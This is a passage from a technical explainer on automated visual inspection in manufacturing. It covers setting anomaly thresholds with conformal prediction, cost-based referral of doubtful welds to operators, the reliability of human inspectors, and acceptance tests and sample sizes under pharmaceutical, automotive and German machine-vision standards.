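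A factory can run the missing test itself, using good parts photographed under a dimmed lamp and parts with a whole-surface defect photographed under the normal one. A remedy is useful only if it lowers the scores of the good parts and leaves those of the defective parts high. If it lowers both, the factory needs evidence from outside the image of the part, such as the reference target mentioned earlier or a good part kept at the station. When the scores of a new batch rise, an operator can photograph the kept part again. If its score has not risen, the operator should suspect the batch and leave the detector as it is.

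## Setting thresholds and referring doubtful parts to a person

Someone must choose a threshold to turn an anomaly score into a verdict. A factory with many good parts and few defective ones can choose a threshold that limits false rejects, but it won't know from this how many defects the station will miss. If a classifier can estimate the probability of a defect, the factory can instead compare the costs of passing each part, rejecting it or referring it to a person.

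### Thresholds from good parts

The simplest method is to score a set of good parts and put the threshold at a high quantile of their scores. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of 1,000 parts' scores, ten parts score above it, so the station should reject about 1% of good parts in production. These calibration parts must be separate from the training parts. A part whose patches were all in PatchCore's memory bank, for example, would score zero because each patch would match itself.

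*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.0189, based on the 99th percentile of good fabric samples. The researchers instead used 0.00245, which flagged all 20 defective images in a test set of 249. Because they chose that value using the same 249 images, they acknowledge that the result does not show how many defects the system would catch on new fabric.

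Conformal prediction gives the quantile method an exact limit on false rejects. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. It compares a new part with *n* calibration parts and calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

The station rejects the part if *p* is at or below a chosen limit α. If two of 99 calibration parts score at least as high as the new part, *p* is 3/100, or 3%, and a station with a 5% limit rejects it.

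A good part is falsely rejected with probability at most α, provided that the calibration parts and the new part are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new good part is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so its chance of landing in the top 5% is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any detector, however poor, because the argument uses only ranks.

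With *n* calibration parts, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 0.1% limit on false rejects needs at least 999 parts. With 500, the smallest *p*-value is about 0.2%, so a station with a 0.1% limit would never reject anything. With 999, it rejects only parts that score higher than all of them. If one of the 999 is a scratched part mislabelled as good, its score may set the threshold and let similar scratches through.

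### Unlucky samples and changed conditions

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a factory might have collected, but a factory normally has only one. With 999 calibration parts and a 0.1% limit, the true false-reject rate exceeds 0.1% whenever all 999 scores fall below the 99.9th percentile for good parts, which has a probability of 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. The probability that the true rate exceeds 0.2% is about 14%.

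A factory that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold needs more parts. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, gives the minimum number *m* as the smallest that satisfies

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ ≥ 0.95.

This requires 299 good parts for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%. Deng also tested a 10% limit, using 150 calibration images of magnetic tiles. In three random splits of the data, one detector rejected 4.8%, 5.2% and 12.3% of the remaining good tiles.

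Adding calibration parts does not help if production images differ from them. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) set a 20% limit on the share of good parts flagged, using four good images of each product, the fewest that allow such a limit. When they added random noise to the test images from MVTec AD, the detector flagged 34.1% of the good ones. On VisA, another public collection, the rate stayed below the limit. The same disturbance can therefore make a threshold too strict on one product and too lenient on another. Drift also breaks exchangeability, but gradually.

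A thousand parts from one morning share the same batch of steel and similar tool wear, so they contain much less information than a thousand parts collected over several months. When images are related, Deng recommends counting batches or other independent units rather than individual images.

Borrowing thresholds from other products does not easily solve the shortage. Thai and Nguyen calculated how many product types a factory would need to certify a threshold for a new type with 95% confidence, without assuming how the scores vary. Even if the existing types produced no false alarms, the factory would need at least 14 types for a 20% limit on false alarms and 59 for a 5% limit. Extra images of the same product do not count towards these totals.

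### Many views and many parts

A limit for each image is not a limit for each part. If a station photographs a part from twelve sides, rejects it when any view exceeds its threshold, and makes independent errors at a rate of 0.1% per view, it rejects

1 − 0.999¹² = 1.2%

of good parts. Dividing the limit by twelve would restore 0.1% per part, but each view would then need at least 11,999 calibration images. It is more economical to take the highest of the twelve scores as the score of the whole part and calibrate on that. This needs only 999 parts and does not assume that the views are independent, though the scores from different views have to be on comparable scales.

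The station could instead reject a part only when two views look suspicious, as the ring cell does. If errors in different views were independent, the false-reject rate would fall to about 0.007%, but the station would pass any part whose defect is visible from only one side.

Precision can be poor even with a limit on false rejects. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of good parts among the rejects. It sorts the *p* values of a batch of *m* parts, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest value is at most *k*α/*m*, and rejects the *k* parts with the smallest values. Rejecting a single defect in a batch of 1,000 at a 10% limit requires a *p* value of 0.01% or less, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration parts. The procedure also needs *p* values for the whole batch, so it can't be used on a conveyor that must eject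 each part immediately.

### Missed defects

None of these limits applies to false accepts, so a detector that scored parts at random would satisfy the 0.1% limit while missing 99.9% of defects.

Real detectors can also miss many defects at a threshold that keeps false rejects within the set limit. Deng tested three detectors on real production defects photographed with three optical methods. With false rejects limited to 10%, the average rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. In the best case, the AUROC was 97.4%, but the detector caught only 70.7% of small point defects. That share ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on which good images Deng used for training and calibration, although the AUROC barely changed. In another case, PatchCore caught 13.0% of the defects.

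A factory needs some defective parts to find out what its threshold misses. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) compares thresholds set with and without such parts. For one detector, the threshold set from good parts alone caught 98.3% of defects with a precision of 84.7%. Using labelled defects raised precision to 93.8% but lowered the detection rate to 92.2%. The study recommends starting with good parts and requalifying the system as defects accumulate.

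Artificial defects may help in the meantime. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) generates them at four levels of severity by editing pictures of good parts. The mildest defects, close to the threshold, were the most informative for comparing detectors. However, tests on artificial defects do not show how the station handles real ones.

### The costs of passing, rejecting and referring

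A station that can refer parts needs two thresholds, one between passing and referring and another between referring and rejecting. Statisticians call referral a "reject option", where "reject" means that the classifier declines to decide, not that it scraps the part. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and referrals in 1970, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) combines the idea with conformal prediction. In the simplest case, where every error costs 1 and every referral costs *t*, the classifier should refer a part whenever the probability of its most likely class is below 1 − *t*. If a referral costs a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should refer the part whenever that probability is below 90%.

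Errors rarely cost the same in a factory. Confiance AI uses these costs in the Renault weld challenge:

| | Pass | Reject | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective weld | 3,000 | 26.4 | 41 |
| Good weld | 0.4 | 30 | 20 |

If *p* now stands for the probability that the weld is defective, the expected costs are

- pass: 3,000p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 2,999.6p
- reject: 26.4p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 3.6p
- refer: 41p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 21p.

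Passing and referring a weld cost the same when the probability of a defect, *p*, is 19.6/2,978.6, or 0.66%. Referring and rejecting cost the same when *p* is 10/24.6, or 41%. The station should therefore pass a weld only if *p* is below about 0.66%, refer it if *p* is between 0.66% and 41%, and reject it above that. A weld that is 95% likely to be good costs 150 to pass, 30 to reject and 21 to refer.

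About 2.2% of the welds in the dataset are defective. A model with no information about individual welds would have to give each of them that probability of being defective. At that probability, passing a weld costs 66.4 on average, rejecting it 29.9 and referring it 20.5, so the model should refer every weld. This is consistent with the challenge's scoring system, in which a program that always returns UNKNOWN gets about 10 points out of 100, and programs that always return OK or always return KO get very low scores. A perfect program would cost about 0.97 per weld, so a useful one has to cost between 0.97 and 20.5.

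The lower threshold depends heavily on the cost of an escape. Halving that cost to 1,500 would double the threshold to 1.3%, and multiplying it by ten would reduce the threshold to 0.07%. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation notes that an escape costs more on some seams than on others, so each seam should have its own threshold. It also states that a defective weld must never receive an OK verdict. The cost rule cannot meet that requirement, because it passes welds with up to a one in 152 chance of being defective.

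### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the welds given a 1% probability of a defect are defective. If the classifier gives a group of welds a probability of 0.5% when 5% of them are defective, the station passes them at an average cost of 150, when referring them would have cost 21. Overestimating the probability costs less. If the classifier gives 5% to welds of which only 0.1% are defective, the station refers them at an average cost of 20, when passing them would have cost 3.4.

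Calibration is hard to check at the low probabilities where it matters most. If a thousand welds each have a 0.66% probability of being defective, only six or seven will be defective on average, and that number varies a lot by chance. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images* (Chen and Zeng, 2026) had 49 defective welds in its whole calibration set.

Chen and Zeng trained the same type of network on the challenge's images in two ways. With ordinary training, the network recognised 49.8% of defective welds. Giving defective welds more weight in training raised this to 90.8%, but it also raised the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates from 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points. They also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the raw scores by one fitted number. This increased the average cost of the cost rule's decisions, perhaps because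 good welds outnumber defective ones by about 45 to 1 and dominate the fitting.

An average over all welds can hide poor calibration on the defective ones, so Confiance AI measures calibration separately for defective and good welds. Its description gives defective welds a weight of 0.8 and good welds 0.2, but its formula reverses these weights.

Calibration on ordinary images also does not carry over to OOD images. The black frame described earlier, with raw scores of 4 for "good" and 0 for "defective", has a defect probability of 1.8%, so the cost rule happens to refer it. If the score for "good" were 6, the defect probability would be 0.25% and the rule would pass the weld. But a black frame contains no information about the weld, so the true probability is still about 2.2%, and passing it costs three times as much as referring it. The station therefore has to screen each image first,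 and should refer any that fails without calculating the costs.

### Combining conformal prediction with costs

Chen and Zeng's method uses the cost rule only for welds that a conformal step leaves undecided. It has four steps:

1. The classifier gives a probability to each label, OK and KO. The method converts each probability into a strangeness score by subtracting it from 1.
2. It sorts the OK scores of the good calibration welds and the KO scores of the defective ones. In a group of *n* welds, the score with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, becomes the limit for that label.
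3. For a new weld, it keeps each label whose score is within that label's limit.
4. If one label remains, that is the verdict. If both or neither remain, the method chooses whichever of the three actions has the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the limits are 0.30 for OK and 0.97 for KO. A weld with a 5% probability of a defect scores 0.05 for OK and 0.95 for KO. Both scores are within their limits, so both labels remain and the cost rule refers the weld. At a probability of 2%, the KO score is 0.98, which exceeds its limit. Only OK remains, so the method passes the weld, although the cost rule alone would have referred it. Passing it is reasonable if the classifier rarely gives defective welds a probability as low as 2%, and the KO limit is based on how often that happens.

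Setting a separate threshold for each class protects the rare class. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, explain that a single threshold can keep the true label among the possible labels for 90% of all cases but for under 1% of rare ones. In their tests on 15 tabular datasets, separate thresholds raised the share of rare cases that kept their true label by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

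The separate limits guarantee that at most a share α of defective welds lose the KO label. But Chen and Zeng used only half of their calibration welds to set the limits, which included about 24 defective ones. With 24, the method can't drop the KO label unless α is at least 1/25, or 4%.

They tested six decision methods on 4,552 welds, 100 of them defective, first with the official costs and then with referral ten times as expensive. The table gives the average cost per weld.

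| Decision method | Weighted network, official costs | Weighted network, referral ×10 | Ordinary network, official costs | Ordinary network, referral ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no referral | 7.49 | 7.49 | 33.85 | 33.85 |
| Cost rule alone | 9.15 | 10.50 | 9.44 | 11.28 |
| Conformal, one limit | 5.28 | 17.12 | 7.98 | 23.36 |
| Conformal, separate limits | 5.87 | 17.46 | 7.96 | 15.58 |
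| One limit, then cost rule | 5.37 | 5.87 | 9.44 | 11.28 |
| Separate limits, then cost rule | 5.89 | 6.49 | 9.21 | 9.59 |

The last row is Chen and Zeng's method. At the official costs, it is never the cheapest, and conformal prediction without the cost rule does better on both networks. When referral costs ten times as much, their method is cheapest on the ordinary network and second cheapest on the weighted one. Chen and Zeng state that it is not the best in every setting and recommend it for avoiding very expensive failures. They also acknowledge that the conformal guarantee covers only the first stage, not the final verdict.

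The cost rule would be the best possible rule if the probabilities were right. On the weighted network, however, the cost rule alone costs more than the classifier without any referral, which shows how much poor calibration matters. On the ordinary network, the classifier alone costs 33.85, more than referring every weld.

The test with expensive referral is less relevant to Renault than it looks, because it raises the cost of referring a weld but leaves the cost of rejecting one at about 30. At Renault, an operator reviews both rejected and referred images, so if the operator's time became ten times as expensive, rejection would cost more too. In the test, referral costs 200 + 210*p*, which is more than rejection at any probability, so the methods that end with the cost rule never refer a weld and save money by rejecting doubtful ones.

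Chen and Zeng repeated the experiment with 100 random divisions of the calibration welds, but used the same trained networks and test welds each time. The results therefore don't show how much the costs would vary with a newly trained network or another month's production.

### Workload

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the highest review cost at which referral is worthwhile. It is the average saving in error costs across all parts, divided by the share of parts referred. On the weighted network, conformal prediction with one limit refers about 6% of welds. Given the costs in the table, this method remains cheaper than the classifier alone until referral costs about 2.7 times the official amount. On the ordinary network, which makes more errors, it remains cheaper until referral costs about 16 times that amount.

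These calculations assume every referral costs the same, but an operator can review only so many images an hour. If a line makes 1,000 welds an hour and an operator needs 15 seconds for each image, a 6% referral rate takes up a quarter of the operator's time. If a lamp fails and the station refers everything, images arrive about four times as fast as one operator can review them. The factory needs a rule for this in advance, such as stopping the line when the queue reaches a set length, because otherwise someone under pressure may approve the backlog without reviewing it.

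In electronics, false alarms already make up much of what people review. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes stations that photograph soldered circuit boards and send every suspicious board to a person, who finds that many are good. Some researchers add a second model to clear the good boards before they reach the operator. This reduces the workload, but any defective board cleared by the second model is an escape, so that model needs the same comparison of costs as the first.

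### How well people judge what they receive

The cost matrix assumes that the operator judges correctly. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people find 50–80% of defective machined parts when they inspect every part, and that reaching the upper end takes considerable training. Those figures come from routine inspection of whole parts, so they may not apply to an operator who looks closely at a few doubtful images.

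Singh and colleagues allow for such mistakes by adding the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the cost of referral. If an operator misses 20% of defective welds, referring a defective weld costs 41 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 641. Suppose that rejection is final and needs no review. Referral is then cheapest only when the probability of a defect is between 0.82% and 1.6%, instead of between 0.66% and 41%. If the operator misses half of the defects, referral is never the cheapest action. At Renault, the operator also reviews rejected welds, so the same mistakes make rejection more expensive too. The upper threshold therefore stays at 41%, but the operator can miss defects in both referred and rejected welds.

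Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, report that people tend to shift responsibility for decisions onto machines, and that relying too much on machines can make people overlook cases that need their own judgement. If a station refers only suspicious images, its operator may begin to agree with the software every time.

*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes software that selects suspicious images of silicon sensors for an inspector. As a precaution, the researchers add 10% of the images it considers normal. The software cleared 85% of 5,030 test images and missed 2.5% of the abnormal ones. Adding a tenth of the cleared images would increase the inspector's share from 15% to about 24% of all images. This is substantially more work, but it gives the factory a continuing sample of what the software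 passes, which can reveal missed defects.

Showing operators where the software found a problem can help them decide whether to accept its result. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments. Workers who saw the software's result with a heat map of the image regions behind it performed better than those who saw only the result. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* examines the same kind of highlighting in a simulated chocolate factory and also finds disadvantages. A highlight in the wrong place can draw attention away from the real defect.

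A heat map does not help with an image that failed input screening, so the station has to send the operator the part itself or take another photograph.

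## Acceptance criteria and the tests that prove them

Before an inspection station goes into production, the customer and the supplier have to agree on how many errors it may make and on a test that can show it stays within that limit. Makers of injectable medicines use human inspectors' performance as the standard, while car suppliers and engineers who look for cracks in aircraft work to fixed limits. With either kind of target, the number of defective parts in the test limits what a good result can prove.

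### Matching human inspectors

European rules for sterile medicines require automated inspection to do at least as well as manual inspection. For small defects, this is a modest standard. In the standard manual method, an inspector looks at each vial for five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. Gassenbauer (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection*, puts this method's chance of finding a 50-micrometre particle in a 10-millilitre vial of clear solution at about 4%.

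The usual comparison is the Knapp test, which Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug maker LEO Pharma carried it out:

1. The factory prepares a kit in which about 10% of the containers hold a particle and the rest are good. LEO Pharma used particles of glass, steel, plastic, fibre and piston seal, in several sizes.
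2. Five inspectors each examine the whole kit ten times. A container's detection probability is the share of these 50 inspections in which they reject it.
3. Containers with a detection probability of at least 70% form the reject zone. Those below 30% form the acceptance zone, and the rest are in a grey zone.
4. The machine inspects the same containers repeatedly. Its average detection probability in the reject zone must be at least as high as the inspectors' average there.

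Suppose a kit has five defective containers with these (invented) results:

| Container | Detected by people | Detected by machine | Reject zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | No |
| B | 50% | 96% | No |
| C | 74% | 60% | Yes |
| D | 90% | 98% | Yes |
| E | 100% | 100% | Yes |

In the reject zone, people's detection rate averages 88% and the machine's 86%, so the machine fails the test. Over all five containers, the machine averages 89% and people 67%. The test excludes containers A and B because people don't detect them reliably, so finding defects that people miss there doesn't improve the machine's result.

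An average can also hide a serious weakness. With 80 containers in the reject zone and a human average of 88%, a machine that always found the same 71 and always missed the other nine would score 88.75% and pass. If those nine were the only ones with glass in them, the factory would have approved a machine that cannot detect glass. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide to inspecting injectable medicines, recommends comparing the machine with people separately for each category of defect, which would reveal such a weakness.

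LEO Pharma also had to check that the machine rejected containers for the right reason, since it could mistake a harmless bubble for a particle in a container that held both. Fifty runs through several cameras produced about 4,000 image sequences to review, so the company used published statistical tables to find the smallest adequate number of runs. For a detection rate of 88%, the tables give a constant of 914. Dividing this by the number of containers in the reject zone gives the number of runs needed, which is 12 for 80 containers and 31 for 30 containers.

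Inspecting 80 containers twelve times gives 960 inspections of only 80 particles. The repeated runs show how consistently the machine finds a given particle as it drifts through the liquid. They provide little evidence of how well it finds kinds of particles that the kit lacks.

The Knapp criterion covers only defective containers, so a machine that rejected everything would pass with 100%. The factory therefore needs a separate limit on false rejects. For human inspectors, Posset and colleagues suggest a limit of 5–10% in the qualification test. In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado of the drug maker Amgen cites industry-wide estimates that conventional automated inspection rejects up to 20% of acceptable products, and sometimes more, because it misclassifies glare as cracks and bubbles as particles.

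Syntegon, which supplied Amgen with a syringe inspection machine, reports that adding a trained network raised the particle detection rate by 70% and cut false detections by 60%. Without the original rates, these figures are not enough to determine whether the machine meets a given target. If the 70% is a relative increase, the old detection rate was at most 59%, since the new one cannot exceed 100%.

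### Fixed limits for cars and for cracks

Car suppliers use attribute measurement system analysis to assess inspections that end in a verdict rather than a measurement. In a typical study, three people judge the same 50 parts three times each, without knowing their earlier answers. The Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American trade body, publishes guideline limits in its reference manual. An inspector is acceptable if they make at least 90% of decisions correctly, miss at most 2% of defective parts and reject at most 5% of good parts. An inspector who misses up to 5% of defective parts and rejects up to 10% of good parts is marginal.

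If 16 of the 50 parts are defective, an inspector who checks each part three times has 48 chances to miss a defect, and a single miss (2.1%) exceeds the 2% limit. The same study could assess a camera station, but checking 16 defective parts three times gives much weaker evidence than checking 48 different ones once, because a fixed network that misses a crack once will probably miss it all three times.

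Non-destructive testing uses methods such as ultrasound and X-rays to find cracks in aircraft parts and other critical components. The usual target is to show with 95% confidence that a method detects at least 90% of flaws of a stated size. Finding 29 out of 29 such flaws meets this target, because a method that detected only 90% of them would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%).

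Aircraft inspection can tolerate a miss rate of up to 10% because engineers can schedule inspections so that a missed crack of the stated size will not become dangerous before the next inspection. A camera at the end of a welding line usually inspects each part only once, so it needs a lower miss rate. Stating the flaw size would still be useful there, because a customer can test the claim that a station finds 99% of cracks longer than 2 millimetres. If the claim didn't specify a size, the test result would depend on how many tiny cracks the test set contained.

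### The draft European rules for AI in medicine manufacturing

PIC/S's *Annex 22* would require a comparison with existing practice for any trained model that directly affects a medicine's quality. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year.

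The manufacturer must first describe the input sample space, meaning all the common and rare variations in the data the model will receive, along with its limitations and possible erroneous inputs. Someone who knows the production process must take responsibility for the description and get it approved before acceptance testing starts. For a camera station, this is much the same as writing the operating conditions.

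Where it makes sense, the manufacturer then divides the sample space into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, material, or type and severity of defect. Each subgroup can have its own acceptance criteria and needs enough test data for adequate statistical confidence. Pharmaceutical Online describes what can go wrong without subgroups. One company's model for rating the risk of factory incidents always rated those at one packaging site as medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile", which packaging staff had little reason to use. Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it, and reviewers found the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site. An inspection network trained on images taken under one factory's lighting could fail in a similar way at another factory.

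The criteria must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. That process must therefore be measured before a target is set. The Knapp test does this for particles, but many factories have never measured how often their inspectors miss a defect. If inspectors find only half of the defects, a model that finds 51% would meet this requirement, so a manufacturer should set a higher target if the risk to patients calls for one.

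PIC/S also requires test data to be kept strictly separate from training data, including the physical objects photographed, unless the features are independent. If a needle appears in 36 photographs, as at the Bosch station, all 36 should normally go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the network may be tested on scratches it has already learned from another angle. The manufacturer must record how often it uses the test data and justify excluding any of it.

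Two provisions apply to unusual images. When the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a verdict. The manufacturer must also regularly monitor whether the inputs are still within the sample space, using defined measures of drift. A manufacturer could follow both provisions and still pass uninspected vials. A network can be confident about a black frame, so a confidence threshold would not reliably catch it, and a weekly drift check would come too late for the vials photographed in between. The manufacturer should therefore also screen each image.

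Posset and colleagues describe a "grey channel" for containers with an unclear result, a practical counterpart to "undecided". If bubbles caused the doubt, the factory can leave the containers to rest and inspect them again. The channel also takes containers that were in the machine when it stopped, because it may not have finished inspecting them.

The draft covers only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. It advises against generative AI and large language models in critical applications, which would rule out inspecting vials with the kind of general model that Yang and colleagues tried on spot welds. These restrictions may change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announced a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on how the final text might accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and what safeguards they would need.

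### The German machine vision standard

*Industrielle Bildverarbeitung* (2017), Part 3 of a standard from the German engineering and industry associations VDI, VDE and VDMA, covers the acceptance of vision systems that sort parts into classes. Under the standard, the customer and supplier should define the performance measures, mainly the false accept rate and the false reject rate, specify their limits and test them at acceptance. The standard sets no universal error limit because the right limit depends on the task.

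Part 3 derives these rates from the steps of the inspection. In a surface inspection, the system must first find a suspicious spot and then decide whether it is acceptable. If it finds 98% of harmful dents and classifies 97% of those correctly, it rejects 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.1% of parts with one such dent, and the false accept rate is 4.9%. The supplier can use the two figures to see which step to improve. In a blister pack of pills, the positions are known in advance, so the system only has to judge each pocket and combine the results into a verdict on the pack.

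VDI/VDE/VDMA's *Industrielle Bildverarbeitung* (2020), Part 3.1, offers four ways of testing performance:

- **Acceptance sample set:** the parties run an agreed set of parts through the system and compare the verdicts with the acceptance criteria.
- **Hypothesis test:** a statistical sampling plan fixes the number of parts and the acceptance limit before the test.
- **Selectivity analysis:** the parties examine how well the measured values behind the verdicts separate the classes.
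- **Analysis of feature distributions:** they examine how those values are distributed within the classes.

The sample set and the hypothesis test need only the verdicts. The other two methods use the quantities the system bases its verdicts on, so they can get more information from each part. Suppose a station rejects any seal with a gap wider than 1.6 millimetres, and ten defective seals have an average gap of 2.0 millimetres with a standard deviation of 0.1. The limit is four standard deviations below the average. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, only about 0.003% of defective seals would pass. Showing a rate that low by counting errors would take almost 100,000 defective seals.

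That result depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. If the true standard deviation were 0.15, which a sample of ten could easily underestimate, the false accept rate would be 0.4%, more than a hundred times as high. The calculation is also useless for defects that do not widen the gap. An anomaly score could replace the gap, but scores from a neural network often have irregular distributions, and a few strange defects with low scores may account for most of the escapes. Scores can therefore help identify parts close to the threshold, but they are a poor basis for claiming a very low miss rate.

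All four procedures apply only to systems whose classification limits stay constant, because a test of today's limits is not evidence of how a system will perform after they change. RoDA, which aligns a detector with new lighting, would fall outside the standard if it ran automatically during production. Engineers could still run it during a planned stop, freeze the result and repeat the test. Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues (2023) recommend the same approach for medicines in *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products*, arguing that a manufacturer can freeze a trained model and then apply its existing qualification procedure.

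### How many defective parts a test needs

Suppose the true miss rate is *p* and the defective test parts are independent of one another. The station finds each part with probability 1 − *p*, so it finds all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a confidence level *C*, the test should be large enough that a station with a miss rate of *p* would get through it without a miss at most 1 − *C* of the time:

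(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the minimum number of parts:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% requires testing 299 defective parts with no misses (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). At 95% confidence, the number required is approximately three divided by the miss rate. The same calculation gave the number of good parts needed for a reliable threshold.

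A test can also allow a miss if it includes more parts:

| Show a miss rate below | Parts needed with no misses | Parts needed if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Allowing one miss is fairer to a good supplier. A station with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% target, has only a 74% chance of finding all 299 defective parts. With 473 parts and one miss allowed, its chance of passing rises to 92%, while a station with a 1% miss rate still has at most a 5% chance. The parties must choose the rule before the test. If they add parts only after seeing a miss, a bad station gets an extra chance to pass.

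The Bosch station found all 104 defective needles, which shows with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 2.8%. For the weld challenge, a test set of 20% of the images would contain about 100 of the 500 defective welds, so even a perfect result could show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. The fuller set of about 114,000 images has roughly 1,600 defective welds. Testing on all of them without a miss would show a rate below 0.19%, but would leave none for training.

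Testing subgroups separately multiplies the number of defective samples needed. A factory that wanted to show a miss rate below 1% for each combination of three seams and four defect types would need 12 × 299 = 3,588 defective welds. It can reduce this number by demanding strong proof only for dangerous defects and accepting weaker proof for cosmetic ones.

Pooling all types of defect into one test takes fewer parts than testing each type separately, but the result applies only to the mixture tested and can hide a weakness on one type. Suppose only nine of 299 test defects are pores, and the station misses 20% of pores but nothing else. It has a 13% chance of finding all nine and passing. If pores make up a third of the defects in production, it misses 6.7% of defects there.

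Related parts count for less as evidence, as they do among the good parts used to set a threshold. Fifty bad welds from a single broken nozzle may be little better evidence than one. Repeated attempts also weaken the proof. A station with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests on fresh parts. If the supplier repairs the software after each failure and reuses the same parts, the final pass may show only that the software now recognises those parts. This is a good reason to record how often anyone has used the test data.

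### A budget for escapes

A customer cares how many defective parts arrive, and that depends on more than the miss rate in an acceptance test. A reliability budget splits the escapes between images inside and outside the operating conditions:

E = d × [s × m + (1 − s) × u × m′].

Here *E* is the share of all parts that are defective and pass, *d* is the share of parts that are defective, and *s* is the share of images inside the operating conditions. The miss rate is *m* inside those conditions and *m′* outside them. The unscreened fraction, *u*, is the share of images outside the conditions that the input screen does not stop.

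Suppose 2% of parts are defective, 0.5% of images are outside the conditions, and the station passes 80% of the defective parts in such images. The table gives the escapes per million parts for different screens and networks.

| Miss rate inside the conditions | No screen | Screen stops 70% | Screen stops 90% | Screen stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 279 | 223 | 207 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 180 | 124 | 108 | 100 |
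| 0.1% | 100 | 44 | 28 | 21 |

The screen removes a larger share of the escapes when the network is better. If the network's miss rate is 1%, a screen that stops 90% of unfit images removes about a quarter of the escapes. If the miss rate is 0.1%, the same screen removes almost three quarters, because unfit images then cause most of the escapes.

Rearranging the formula gives the unscreened fraction that a target *T* allows:

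u = [T/d − s × m] / [(1 − s) × m′].

For a network with a miss rate of 0.5% and a target of 120 escapes per million, this gives (0.006 − 0.004975)/0.004 = 0.26, so the screen can let through about a quarter of the unfit images. For a target of 100 per million, it can let through only 0.6%. At 90 per million the answer is negative, so even a perfect screen would not be enough and the factory would need a better network. Doing this calculation first can save engineers from spending months improving the wrong component.

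A long-run average can hide an hour in which the station misses many defects. If the flash fails for an hour on a line making 1,000 parts an hour, 20 of them defective, no images fall inside the conditions. With no screen, the station would pass 16 of the 20 defective parts. In normal conditions, a network with a miss rate of 0.5% passes one defective part in ten hours, so the hour without a flash would cause as many escapes as 160 hours of normal operation.

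The formula also assumes that defects are equally common inside and outside the conditions. A worn fixture might both shift the part in the image and spoil the weld. If 10% of parts in unfit images were defective instead of 2%, then without a screen those images would cause 400 escapes per million, not 80.

The formula treats every image that the screen stops as safe, which is true only if the operator finds the defects in the referred parts. If the screen stops 90% of unfit images and the operator misses 20% of the defects in them, the operator's errors add 18 escapes per million, while the unfit images that get past the screen add only eight. Giving the operator better light or more time would prevent more escapes here than improving the screen.

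The budget can reduce the number of defective parts needed for the proof. To show with 95% confidence that the screen lets through less than 10% of unfit images, engineers need 29 unfit images and no misses. They can make these images without defective parts, by dimming a lamp or moving a part. They can avoid testing *m′* by assuming the worst, that the station passes every defective part in an unfit image, but they still have to test the network's miss rate inside the conditions on real defects. For 95% confidence in the total claim, each of the two tests needs a higher level, such as 97.5%. The screen test then takes 36 unfit images, and showing a network miss rate below 0.5% takes 736 defective parts, with no misses in either test.

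### When test images are not enough

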